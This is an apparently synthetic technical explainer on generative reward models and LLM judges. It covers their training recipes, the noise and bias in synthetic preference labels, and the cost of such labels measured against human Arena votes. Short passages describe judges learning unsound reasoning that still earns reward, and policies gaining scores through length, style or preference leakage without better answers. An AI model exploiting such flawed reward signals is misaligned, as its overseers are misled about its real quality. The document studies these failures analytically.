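# Generative reward models as LLM judges: noisy synthetic preference data and the cost of upkeep across domains

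## How a generative reward model is built and used

A generative reward model is a language model that developers train to judge other models' answers in writing, so that its verdicts can serve as the reward in further training. Once an assistant model can write fluently, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can score an answer by checking the result. No such program exists for advice, short stories or most everyday questions, so developers usually collect many choices between pairs of answers, train a second model on those choices and use it to score new answers. Traditionally this second model returned only a number, whereas a generative reward model writes an argument and a verdict.

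Here is a small case. A user writes "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, an early statement of the method, print two machine judgments of this pair. An untrained language model, with instructions to compare the answers, worked through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, found B fuller on most of them, and picked B. The same model after training as a judge noted that the user had asked for two species and that B named three, and it picked A. (Strictly, "dolphin" and "shark" each cover dozens of species, which neither judge mentions. A still comes closer to what the user asked for.)

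### From two answers to a reward

Suppose both answers came from the model its developers are trying to improve, called the *policy*. A person or another language model compares the two answers and records that A is better. This record, which contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, is a *preference label*. If a language model made the comparison, the label is *synthetic preference data*, a term that also covers answer pairs and written judgments generated by a language model.

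The traditional use of such labels is to fit a *scalar reward model*, which reads a prompt *x* and one answer *y* and outputs a single number *r(x, y)*. Structurally it is a language model with one extra layer on top that produces the number. The link between numbers and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_A \succ y_B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)}+e^{r(x,y_B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)$$

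Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73: a 73% chance, on this model, that A wins. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *w* marks the winner and *l* the loser. For the ocean pair the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A, and it would be 1.31 if the label favoured B. Over many thousands of labels, minimising it pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down. Only the gap between the scores matters. Add 100 to both and neither the probability nor the loss changes, which is one reason why developers often measure an answer's reward against that of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

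An *LLM judge* is any large language model used to score or compare answers, whether or not it was trained to do so. A *generative reward model* is an LLM judge that was trained for the task and whose verdicts are used to train a policy. It usually gives its reasons in a *critique* before the verdict, and some versions also write or receive a *rubric*, an explicit list of criteria. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes these critique-based judges from probability-based ones, which write no critique and take their score from the probability of a particular next token, such as "A" or "B".

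A judge can also be pairwise, reading two answers and picking one, or pointwise, reading a single answer and rating it. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of each. A pairwise judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first in its prompt. Pointwise judging is harder to train a language model to do, because the model has to express a rating such as 5.1 in the middle of ordinary prose, with no other answer to compare against.

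Reinforcement learning needs a number, so a pairwise verdict has to become one. Mahan and colleagues do it by turning the Bradley-Terry formula round. If *p* is the judge's probability that an answer beats the reference answer, then

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and *p* can come either from the probability of the verdict token or from a vote. Say the developers sample 32 critiques and 24 of them end in favour of the answer. Then *p* is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, about 1.1. An even split gives zero.

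With rewards in hand, the developers adjust the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

in which π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output has drifted from the copy's, and β sets the price of drifting. On the ocean prompt, rewards from the untrained judge would make longer lists more likely. Rewards from the trained judge would favour lists of exactly two. Over many prompts, whatever a judge leans towards passes into the policy, and this is why the quality of the judge matters more than its modest place in the diagram would suggest.

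Some developers have the judge pick winners and losers from a batch of answers before training begins. They then train the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of each winner relative to its loser without calling a reward model during training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use their own judge this way in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

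### Training the judge, stage by stage

The method in that paper is fairly typical of current practice, and most of its stages would be familiar to anyone who has built an LLM judge since 2024.

Building a generative reward model begins with pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues took about 109,000 pairs, already labeled with preferences, from four existing datasets that together cover general requests, mathematics and code. Other teams make their own pairs by sampling the policy twice, or by producing one answer that they have reason to think is worse.

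A label alone gives the judge only a letter to imitate, so the next step is to have a much larger model, the teacher, write out a judgment of each pair. Chen and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. For each pair, it produced a set of criteria, a finding under each criterion (A, B or a tie), and a final choice. For the ocean pair, the judgment might list "gives exactly two names" with a finding for A, "names live in the ocean" with a tie, and A as the final choice.

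The developers then discard every evaluation whose final choice disagrees with the label. This takes little compute, since a program only has to compare two letters, and it removes many of the teacher's mistakes. But the comparison doesn't show whether the teacher or the label is wrong, so the developers lose the example in either case. They also keep critiques with poor reasoning if the final choice matches the label.

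The developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train a small model to reproduce the surviving evaluations token by token. Chen and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 evaluations, in a single pass over the data. The resulting model writes critiques in the teacher's format, but it may not judge as well as the teacher, because it was trained to copy text without feedback on which of its own critiques lead to wrong verdicts.

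Reinforcement learning supplies that. The judge now reads a pair, writes several critiques of its own, and receives a reward for each. In the simplest version, outcome-only reward, the whole signal is

$$R_{\mathrm{out}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict } v \text{ matches the label } v^{\star}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

usually with a small bonus or penalty for format. The attraction is that no one has to write a model critique. The judge can settle on any line of reasoning that tends to end in the labelled verdict, including lines that the teacher never took, and also, as later sections take up, including unsound ones.

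The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is very often group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For one prompt the model samples a group of *G* outputs, each output *i* gets a reward *R_i*, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of output *i* carries this advantage, so training raises the probability of above-average outputs and lowers that of the rest. Suppose the judge writes eight critiques of the ocean pair and six end in A, as labelled. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right critique gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a separate value model, typically about as large as the one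 under training. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves a great deal of memory but requires many samples; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. A KL penalty like the one above, and a limit on how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, keep the changes small. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of the odd one out grows in magnitude as a group nears unanimity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the method's biases. With seven of eight right, the lone wrong critique gets −2.65. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

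That last fact is why Chen and colleagues' recipe includes a selection step. Before reinforcement learning, they had the fine-tuned judge attempt each remaining pair eight times and kept only the pairs on which it matched the label two to six times. They drew 5,000 of these pairs for 500 steps of training. The selection removes pairs that are trivial for the judge, as well as pairs on which it almost always contradicts the label. Some of the second group are presumably mislabeled, though Chen and colleagues did not design the step to check labels.

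### The 2024 recipes

Mahan and colleagues had already worked out much of this with fewer resources. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and their larger experiment on general requests used 61,000 pairs. They defined four training objectives, whose terms researchers in the field still use. In the formulas below, *c* stands for the critique, *v* for the verdict and π for the judge.

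The plainest is the direct verdict. The judge reads the prompt and the two answers and goes straight to the letter, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{direct}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(v\mid x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

A generative reward model uses a language model as a classifier. Unlike a scalar reward model, it reads both answers together and does not assume that each has its own score.

Rationalisation adds reasons, and obtains them backwards. A model sees the pair *and* the labelled winner and writes an argument that leads to it. The judge, which will not have the label when it works, then learns to produce both argument and verdict:

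$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rat}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(v\mid x,y_1,y_2,c)+\log\pi(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

Almost any competent model will produce the point about counting when given the ocean pair and the letter A, and a point about detail when given the letter B.

For the remaining two objectives Mahan and colleagues borrowed from the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 method for teaching a model to reason from its own successes. The judge writes critiques without sight of the label, the developers keep those that end in the right verdict, and the judge trains on what they kept. Then the cycle repeats. The version they call STaR-SFT does this by ordinary fine-tuning, with the same loss as for rationalisation. STaR-DPO makes use of the failures as well. It pairs a critique and verdict that came out right, (*c_w*, *v_w*), with one that came out wrong, (*c_l*, *v_l*), and minimises

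$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_w,v_w\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_w,v_w\mid x,y_1,y_2)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_l,v_l\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_l,v_l\mid x,y_1,y_2)}\right)\right]$$

The paper omits the leading minus sign that a loss needs. The expression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it replaces an answer's score with how much more likely the judge has become to write a given critique than it was at the start.

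Training on the failures as well as the successes helped. On general requests, STaR-SFT left the judge about as accurate as it was without training, while STaR-DPO matched Bradley-Terry models on familiar data and outperformed them on unfamiliar data. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Think-J*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one set of human preferences by several methods and tested the results on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known winners. Fine-tuning on correct critiques alone brought the model to 74.8%, while a method that also used incorrect ones brought it to 84.1%. A model that can already write plausible judgments seems to gain little from copying good ones, and needs to see which of its own are wrong.

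All of this still requires labelled pairs. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) try to do without human labels, arguing that they are expensive and become outdated as models improve, because they record choices between the answers of older, weaker models. Instead, they generate the losing answer deliberately. A language model first answers the user's prompt normally. It then writes a closely related prompt with a different meaning and answers that as well as it can. For the ocean prompt, the modified version might ask for two species that live in rivers. "River otter and piranha" would be a good answer to that prompt but a bad answer to the original, so no human has to label the pair.

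The judge then trains on these pairs in rounds. Wang and colleagues took 20,582 reasoning prompts from a collection of real users' conversations and built a pair for each. Mixtral, a different model, wrote 15 critiques per pair in the first round, and the current judge wrote them in later rounds. Wang and colleagues kept one randomly chosen critique with the right verdict for each pair and dropped the pair if there was none. They also balanced the numbers of A and B verdicts so that the judge could not gain by favouring a position. Each round fine-tuned the original model again, so errors in one round's weights did not carry directly into the next, though errors in its critiques could. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved and got more pairs right, with the harder pairs added later.

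The original model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4% on RewardBench. Training on labels that required no human effort raised this to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five, level with the best reward models of 2024. The same loop run on a set of human labels reached 87.0%. Most of the gain without human labels came from difficult chat pairs (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). On MT-Bench, a separate test of agreement with human choices, five rounds raised the judge's score only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

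The way the losing answer is generated also matters. When Wang and colleagues simply asked for a bad answer to the original prompt, one round of training reached 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for the modified-prompt method. This is probably because a judge can spot a deliberately bad answer without reading the question closely, but has to check a good answer to a similar question against the prompt to see that it doesn't fit.

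DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judges from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, varies the standard of judgment. The model writes its own principles for each case, then a critique that applies them. It rates answers pointwise, so one model can handle a single answer or several. Its designers call the training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It uses reinforcement learning on text the model produces during training, and it trains the principles along with the critiques. They wanted a judge that could handle general requests, beyond the domains where a program can check answers, and that would become more accurate when it used more computation on a case. Adaptive principles are appealing for a judge that must assess both poems and answers to tax questions, but they mean that much of the decision is made before the critique begins. On the ocean pair, the judge would pick A if its principle was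 to follow the user's instructions exactly, and B if its principle was to favour informative detail.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first worked on the wording of the judge's prompt, then on fine-tuning and DPO, and most recently on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became popular because of the success of reasoning models in mathematics. "Verifiable" has a weaker sense here than in mathematics, because a program can check only that the verdict matches the label, not that the labelled answer is better.

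Earlier fine-tuned judges commonly trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, but Huang and colleagues used 707, with judgments written by a teacher model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They began with 10,000 pairs, kept the 1,496 on which a judge failed at least once in three attempts, merged near-duplicates to get 870, and had 707 left after an accuracy check. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those examples alone raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%.

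For the heavier training that followed, Huang and colleagues tried two reinforcement learning methods, one offline and one online. In the offline method, a helper model is given the verdict to reach and writes a counterpart to each of the judge's critiques, a wrong one where the judge was right and a right one where it was wrong. The pairs are then used to train the judge with a combination of fine-tuning and DPO. This method combines rationalisation with STaR-DPO. The online method uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for the labelled verdict, a penalty of 0.5 for broken format, and a term for the gap between the judge's stated preference strength and the recorded one. They kept the strength scale to three steps because the judge tended to drift towards extreme scores during training.

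The generative judge, which writes out its judgment, clearly outperformed a Bradley-Terry model on one base model and roughly matched it on the other. With under 10,000 training pairs, the better of the two routes brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data and base. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 84.1% and 83.9%.

Feng and colleagues are more sceptical of the standard approach. They argue that a reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict ignores how strong a preference is, which the Bradley-Terry formula captures. In their tests on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, judges trained by GRPO did substantially worse than plain Bradley-Terry models. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO, since they left out the fine-tuning stage that the recipes above rely on. But they also tested RM-R1, a published judge that had gone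 through both stages, and report that it scored only 62.7% on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%.

Their remedy keeps the critique and restores the formula. The judge reads one answer, writes a critique of it, and then faces the question "Is this response good?". The probability of "Yes" is the answer's score. Writing *p⁺* for the average score of the labelled winner over several critiques and *p⁻* for that of the loser, the method weights each pair by

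$$\frac{p^-}{p^++p^-}$$

which is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong order. A pair that the judge already has right by a wide margin therefore contributes little, and a pair that it has badly wrong contributes a lot. Within each pair, critiques that lead to a higher score receive more weight, upwards for the winner and downwards for the loser. Feng and colleagues report gains over all their baselines, by as much as 9.1% in mathematics.

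By 2026 attention had moved to the critique itself. Chen and colleagues add *process supervision*, a training signal on the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. They set aside 10,000 of the teacher's evaluations, broke them up into single criteria, and trained a separate small model to answer one narrow question: under this criterion alone, is A better, is B better, or do they tie? That model never sees the other criteria or the judge's final choice, and its weights stay frozen from then on. During reinforcement learning the judge earns, on top of the outcome reward,

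$$R_{\mathrm{crit}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\ell_i=\ell_i^{\,p}\big]$$

the share of its *m* criterion-level findings ℓ_i that agree with the frozen model's findings. They give the two rewards equal weight. A judge that picks A and then marks every criterion for A, to keep the story straight, collects the full outcome reward but loses on each criterion where the frozen model has a tie or B. A second addition lets the judge learn from high-quality reference rubrics in training, although it must write its own afterwards.

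### Where the money and the labels go in

Before any training starts, the teacher model has to evaluate responses, and people have to label data if the recipe uses human labels. In Chen and colleagues' recipe, a 397-billion-parameter teacher produces 109,000 structured evaluations. The small judge then writes at most about 630,000 critiques in the selection step before reinforcement learning (eight for each of at most 79,000 remaining pairs), and eight more for every pair used in reinforcement learning.

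*DeepSeekMath* trained its policy on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers to each. One pass over a set of that size produces about 9.2 million answers, and a pointwise generative judge would have to write a critique of each one. Voting over 32 critiques per answer would multiply the number of critiques by 32. A scalar reward model only outputs a number for each answer, and Wang and colleagues list the extra computation a generative judge needs as the first limitation of their method. The reward model may also need further training, because *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old one may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed. In one variant, its developers kept training the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

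The pipeline uses each label several times without rechecking it against the two answers, so a labelling error can affect every stage. Suppose the ocean pair had wrongly been labelled B. The filter would discard a teacher's critique that pointed out the miscount and keep one that praised B for its detail. Fine-tuning would then train the judge to write similar critiques. In reinforcement learning, critiques that ended in B would earn a reward of 1, and those that ended in A would earn 0. If the test pairs came from the same labelling process, the finished judge would still score well on them.

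## How synthetic preference labels go wrong

Language models produce preference labels in several ways, each prone to a different kind of mistake. The simplest is to have a model pick the better of two existing answers. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which one model writes several answers to each prompt and another compares them in pairs. This soon gets expensive because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

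Here the error is in the judge's verdict. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributes many of these errors to comparisons in which several qualities matter at once. In the ocean pair, for example, one answer is fuller and the other follows the instruction, and the untrained judge chose the wrong one.

Some wrong labels do far more damage than others. Shen and colleagues point out that training on a judge's labels amounts to training on real labels with each example multiplied by a weight

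$$\beta=\frac{P_{\mathrm{judge}}(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{P_{\mathrm{real}}(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

Suppose 99 people in 100 would pick A, and the judge reverses the human choice one time in five. The label "B" then appears about 21% of the time, against 1% in real data, so its weight (the ratio of the two rates) is about 21. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, the same error rate gives "B" a weight of only 1.04. Judge errors are therefore fairly harmless on close calls, but on clear cases they train the reward model on preferences that almost no one holds.

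Shen and colleagues tested judge-made labels on three datasets, with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, as the judge. They trained small reward models either on the original labels alone or on a mixture of the two. The mixture lowered accuracy on all three datasets with Gemini-Nano-1, Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS as base models. The losses ranged from under 1 point on summaries of Reddit posts to 6 points on question answering.

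### Writing the loser to order

A model can also write the worse answer on purpose, so that no one has to compare the two afterwards. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model does this by answering a slightly different prompt. An older method, contrast distillation, instructs a model to write one good answer and one bad one, and labels each by the instruction that produced it.

In RMBoost, the method of Shen and colleagues, a model first answers the prompt. The developers decide whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model rewrites its first answer in that direction, using a list of qualities to change. For a summary, the instruction might be to make coverage and accuracy worse. A judge can then check the finished pair. Leaving out this check lowered results by only 0.6 points on question answering and not at all on summaries, which suggests that most of the labels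 were already right.

The trouble with these pairs lies in the answers. A summary that a model has sabotaged to order may look unlike anything the policy would write by itself, and a reward model can learn to recognise the sabotage. In terms of the weight above, the label drops out and what remains is

$$\beta=\frac{P(y_2\mid x,y_1,\text{label},\text{instruction})}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

which is far from 1 when the rewritten answer is one that the model would rarely produce unprompted.

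With Gemini-Nano-1 as the base, adding the rewritten pairs to the original data raised accuracy from 63.7% to 68.0% on question answering and from 74.6% to 77.3% on summaries. Without the list of qualities, question-answering accuracy fell back to 63.7%, so the whole gain there depended on detailed instructions. The rewritten pairs did less well as a replacement for the original data. On summaries, the model trained only on rewritten pairs reached 71.5%, compared with 74.6% for the original data alone.

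### Keeping the best and worst of many samples

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) train a base judge on existing preferences, sample 64 of the policy's own answers to each new prompt, and run a tournament between them. They get cleaner labels by pairing only the best answer with the worst and labeling the best as preferred.

On the Reddit summaries, a reward model trained on half of the human labels agreed with 70.9% of held-out human choices. Accuracy fell to 70.2% when Pace and colleagues added ordinary pairs of samples labeled by the base judge, but rose to 72.5% when they added best-and-worst pairs. Pairing the best answer with a random one gave 69.5%, so choosing a good winner wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

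Pace and colleagues back the method with a theorem. If the base judge's preference probability is within ε of the true one for every possible pair, then as the number of samples grows, the new label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% for an ε of 0.1. But the condition has to hold for the extreme answers too, where a judge with a systematic fault is likely to be least accurate. If it overrates long answers, the one it scores highest out of 64 will tend to be long, and the new label will reflect that bias with high confidence. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large pool could exploit the base judge's faults. They saw no sign of this with pools of up to 64, although they measured the accuracy of the new labels by prompting GPT-4, which may share some of the same biases.

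The gains were also smaller where the base judge was weaker. On a set of human choices about helpfulness, for example, the base judge reached only 66.9%. A method that uses a judge to generate its labels can't easily become much more accurate than that judge.

Tao and colleagues expand a small labelled set without collecting new verdicts. They turn each answer into an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, then make slightly altered copies of the embedding and give them the original label. This takes very little compute. Their analysis shows that the copies keep the original preference order if the changes are small and the original gap in quality is large. By the same reasoning, copying a wrong label produces several wrong labels.

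### Labels that pass for ground truth

It is easy to forget where preference labels came from once they are published. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for general requests, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Pace and colleagues note that GPT-4 rated these answers. Developers usually turn the ratings into pairs, with the top-rated answer as the winner and one of the others as the loser. Yet Shen and colleagues describe their "real" training data, which includes UltraFeedback, as human rated.

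A reward model that scores 90% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs picks the response GPT-4 rated higher 90% of the time. Shen and colleagues' models scored much higher on UltraFeedback than on the human-labelled summaries (93.0% against 80.5% for Gemini-Nano-2 on original data alone). This is partly because they kept only pairs with ratings at least 1.5 points apart. GPT-4's ratings may also be more consistent than the choices of many people, and so easier to predict.

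It also weakens the standard filter described earlier, in which developers discard a teacher's critique if its verdict disagrees with the label. Suppose the labeler and the teacher are each right on 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the remaining verdicts are right, so the filter is worth having. If they were instead trained on similar text and share some biases, they might both be wrong on the same 10% of pairs. They would then agree on 80% of pairs, but only 87.5% of the remaining verdicts would be right. If all their mistakes coincide, they always agree and the filter removes nothing. This last case looks best to the developers because they see perfect agreement and lose no data.

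### An LLM judge against 155,577 human votes

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with people on an unusually large scale. On Arena, a public website, users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. Driss and colleagues took every single-turn comparison with a winner from two of Arena's published datasets, 155,577 in total. They gave each prompt and its two answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked it to pick the answer that better served the user, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applied, creativity.

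Gemini's choice matched the human vote in 68.12% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It disagreed with the voters on about 49,600 pairs.

To see what this does to training, write a label as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B, and suppose that a labeller flips the true label *y* at random with probability *e*. The average label is then

$$(1-e)\,y+e\,(-y)=(1-2e)\,y$$

so the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, while the scatter of individual labels stays about the same. Because scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs about

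$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many noisy labels to learn as much as from clean ones. If the human votes are the truth, then *e* is 0.3188, the signal per label shrinks to 0.36 of its original strength, and Gemini's labels are worth about one human vote for every 7.6.

The same factor applies when a generative reward model trains on outcome-only reward. A right verdict receives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *e*, and a wrong verdict receives it with probability *e*. The average reward is therefore only 1 − 2*e* higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one. At this error rate, the difference is 0.36, compared with 1 if the labels had no errors.

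### How good the judge could be

All of this treats the voters as infallible, and they are members of the public who may not have checked either answer. Let *h* be the probability that a vote is right and *j* the probability that the judge is right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a=hj+(1-h)(1-j)$$

With *a* fixed at 0.6812, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on what one assumes about the votes.

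| Assumed accuracy of the human votes | Implied accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% |

In the third row, the judge and the voters are assumed, not measured, to be equally good. A label from either is then worth about 0.36 of a perfect one, so replacing votes with Gemini's verdicts would not reduce label quality, and the only cost would be running Gemini. The same 68% agreement is also compatible with a judge that is much worse or much better than the voters.

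Independence is a strong assumption as well. Keep the votes at 80% and drop it. If the judge is right every time the voters are wrong, its accuracy is 88%. If it repeats every one of their mistakes and makes its own besides, its accuracy is 48%, slightly worse than a coin. Both judges would agree with the voters on exactly 68.12% of pairs. (This also leaves aside the many prompts on which two people with different standards could reasonably choose differently.)

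*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the older judges GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human vote 67.7% and 67.3% of the time on a separate set of about 16,000 Arena comparisons, while the paper's own scalar reward model reached 77.3%. Unless similar votes were in that model's training data, which came from more than 40 public sources, voters' choices follow a regular pattern that off-the-shelf judges miss. The limit may therefore not lie mostly in the votes, even though the much newer Gemini 3 Flash has a figure hardly higher than those of the two older judges. The agreement rate would be the same whether the pattern reflects quality or a liking for a certain style of answer.

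The votes are a poor guide in some subjects. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on all 155,577 of them and tested it on mathematics, science and coding pairs labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of correctness. Its loss was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 that guessing gives. They attribute this to the difference between the two kinds of data, though the model's small size, half a billion parameters, may also have contributed. Even so, measuring a judge's accuracy requires pairs for which someone has established the better answer. Agreement with votes shows how well a judge predicts votes, which is useful to a developer who wants to please the same voters.

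### What the labels did to reward models

Driss and colleagues also trained scalar reward models on the two kinds of label. These models were built on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the generative judges discussed so far. One training set had 45,000 human votes, another had Gemini's labels for 110,000 different pairs, and a third combined them. The synthetic set was larger, as is usual, because synthetic labels are cheap. The models were tested on 547 human-labelled pairs with expert-level prompts.

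With ordinary training, the 45,000 human votes gave the best result, and the 110,000 synthetic labels from Gemini gave a poor one. Training on both gave a result in between, worse than with the human votes alone.

The noise arithmetic accounts for this surprisingly well. Since the test labels are themselves human votes, it is fair here to treat the votes as the truth. At the rate of one for every 7.6, the Gemini labels are worth about 14,000 votes, far fewer than 45,000. For an unweighted mixture, the number of equivalent votes is

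$$\frac{\big(45{,}000+0.36\times110{,}000\big)^2}{155{,}000}\approx 46{,}000$$

which is almost exactly where the developers started. The extra signal and the extra noise cancel. If they gave each Gemini label 0.36 of the weight of a human vote, the mixture would be worth about 59,000.

Driss and colleagues don't set such weights by hand. They learn a separate weight for every training example from a small set of trusted pairs, in this case 3,000 expert-level votes kept apart from the test set. The method trains a reward model with all weights equal, measures its loss *L′* on the trusted pairs, and works out how that loss would change if each training example had counted slightly more or less. This requires differentiating through the training process 𝒜 itself. It then adjusts the weights *w* by

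$$w\leftarrow\big[\,w-\eta\,\nabla_w L'(\mathcal{A}(w))\,\big]_+$$

where η is the step size and the bracket sets negative weights to zero. Examples that made the model worse on the trusted pairs lose influence, and the cycle repeats.

Weighting brought the model trained only on Gemini's labels much closer to the one trained on human votes, and it made the model trained on the combined set the best of all. Some of this improvement would occur even if Gemini's errors were purely random, as the arithmetic for the combined set shows. The improvement on Gemini's labels alone is more informative, because weighting can't correct for errors when every label is equally likely to be wrong. The method either learned to give less weight to the kinds of pairs where errors cluster, or gave more weight to prompts resembling the expert-level ones. Probably both happened, since training sets containing only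 human votes improved too.

The learned weights sometimes overfitted the trusted pairs. On the full set of human votes, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it.

### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

A developer can compensate for random flips by collecting more labels. At an error rate of 32%, this takes 7.6 times as many, which may be affordable when a language model does the labelling. But more labels only reinforce a bias in the reward model, because the bias skews every batch in the same direction.

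Driss and colleagues prove a simple version of this for linear regression. The true score depends on one feature of an example. A second feature is irrelevant, but on half of the examples the labeller nudges the score by a small amount δ in the direction of that feature. One can think of the first as quality and the second as length. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the fitted model settles on

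$$\text{quality}+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\times\text{length}$$

so about 0.4δ of the bias remains however much data the developer collects. Further training on a small set of clean examples reduces the error without removing it. Choosing which of the original examples to learn from, with the clean set as a guide, can bring it to zero, because half of the labels were clean all along. The proof assumes a perfect search over all possible selections, which no practical method performs.

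Length is an obvious possible source of bias in real data. In the Arena votes, the shorter answer won in only 40.3% of pairs, so people tend to prefer longer answers too, though some of that preference is surely justified. Shen and colleagues found that both RMBoost and contrast distillation also tended to produce synthetic pairs in which the winner was longer. RMBoost's length ratios were closer than contrast distillation's to those in the original data.

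Automatic selection of training data can itself create a length bias. Driss and colleagues tried several older methods that score each training example by its estimated usefulness and keep the top scorers. When they used one of these methods, TracIn, to keep only the top 10%, the shorter answer was the preferred one in 80.6% of the remaining pairs. The resulting reward model had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues describe the skew in their main text as being towards longer answers, but the counts in their appendix show the opposite. They note that they have not shown that the skew caused the bad result.

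Liu and colleagues report results on style more broadly from RM-Bench, a test that pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies the presentation. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 picked the correct answer 71.9% of the time when the two answers matched in style, but only 42.1% of the time when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. Four of the nine earlier reward models in the comparison fell below 50% in the second condition. These models were trained on mixtures of human and synthetic preferences, so we can't attribute the whole effect to synthetic labels, but 20 or 30 points is a large bias to pass on to a policy.

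Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, is easier to deal with. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in one comparison out of ten, regardless of content. If the developers always list a stronger model's answer first, the labels will systematically favour that model. If they shuffle the order, half of those choices will be right by chance, and the bias becomes a random error rate of 5%, which can be offset with about 23% more labels. Liu and colleagues shuffle the order for this reason. In one of their evaluations, Pace and colleagues swap the answers and count a draw if GPT-4 prefers a different answer after the swap.

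Shuffling the answers does not help when the judge favours those written by its own model family, because the family's patterns are in the text itself. A similar problem, *preference leakage*, occurs when the model that produced the training data is the same as, or closely related to, the one that grades the result. The trained model learns the first model's patterns and the grader scores them highly, so the score rises even though the answers may be no better.

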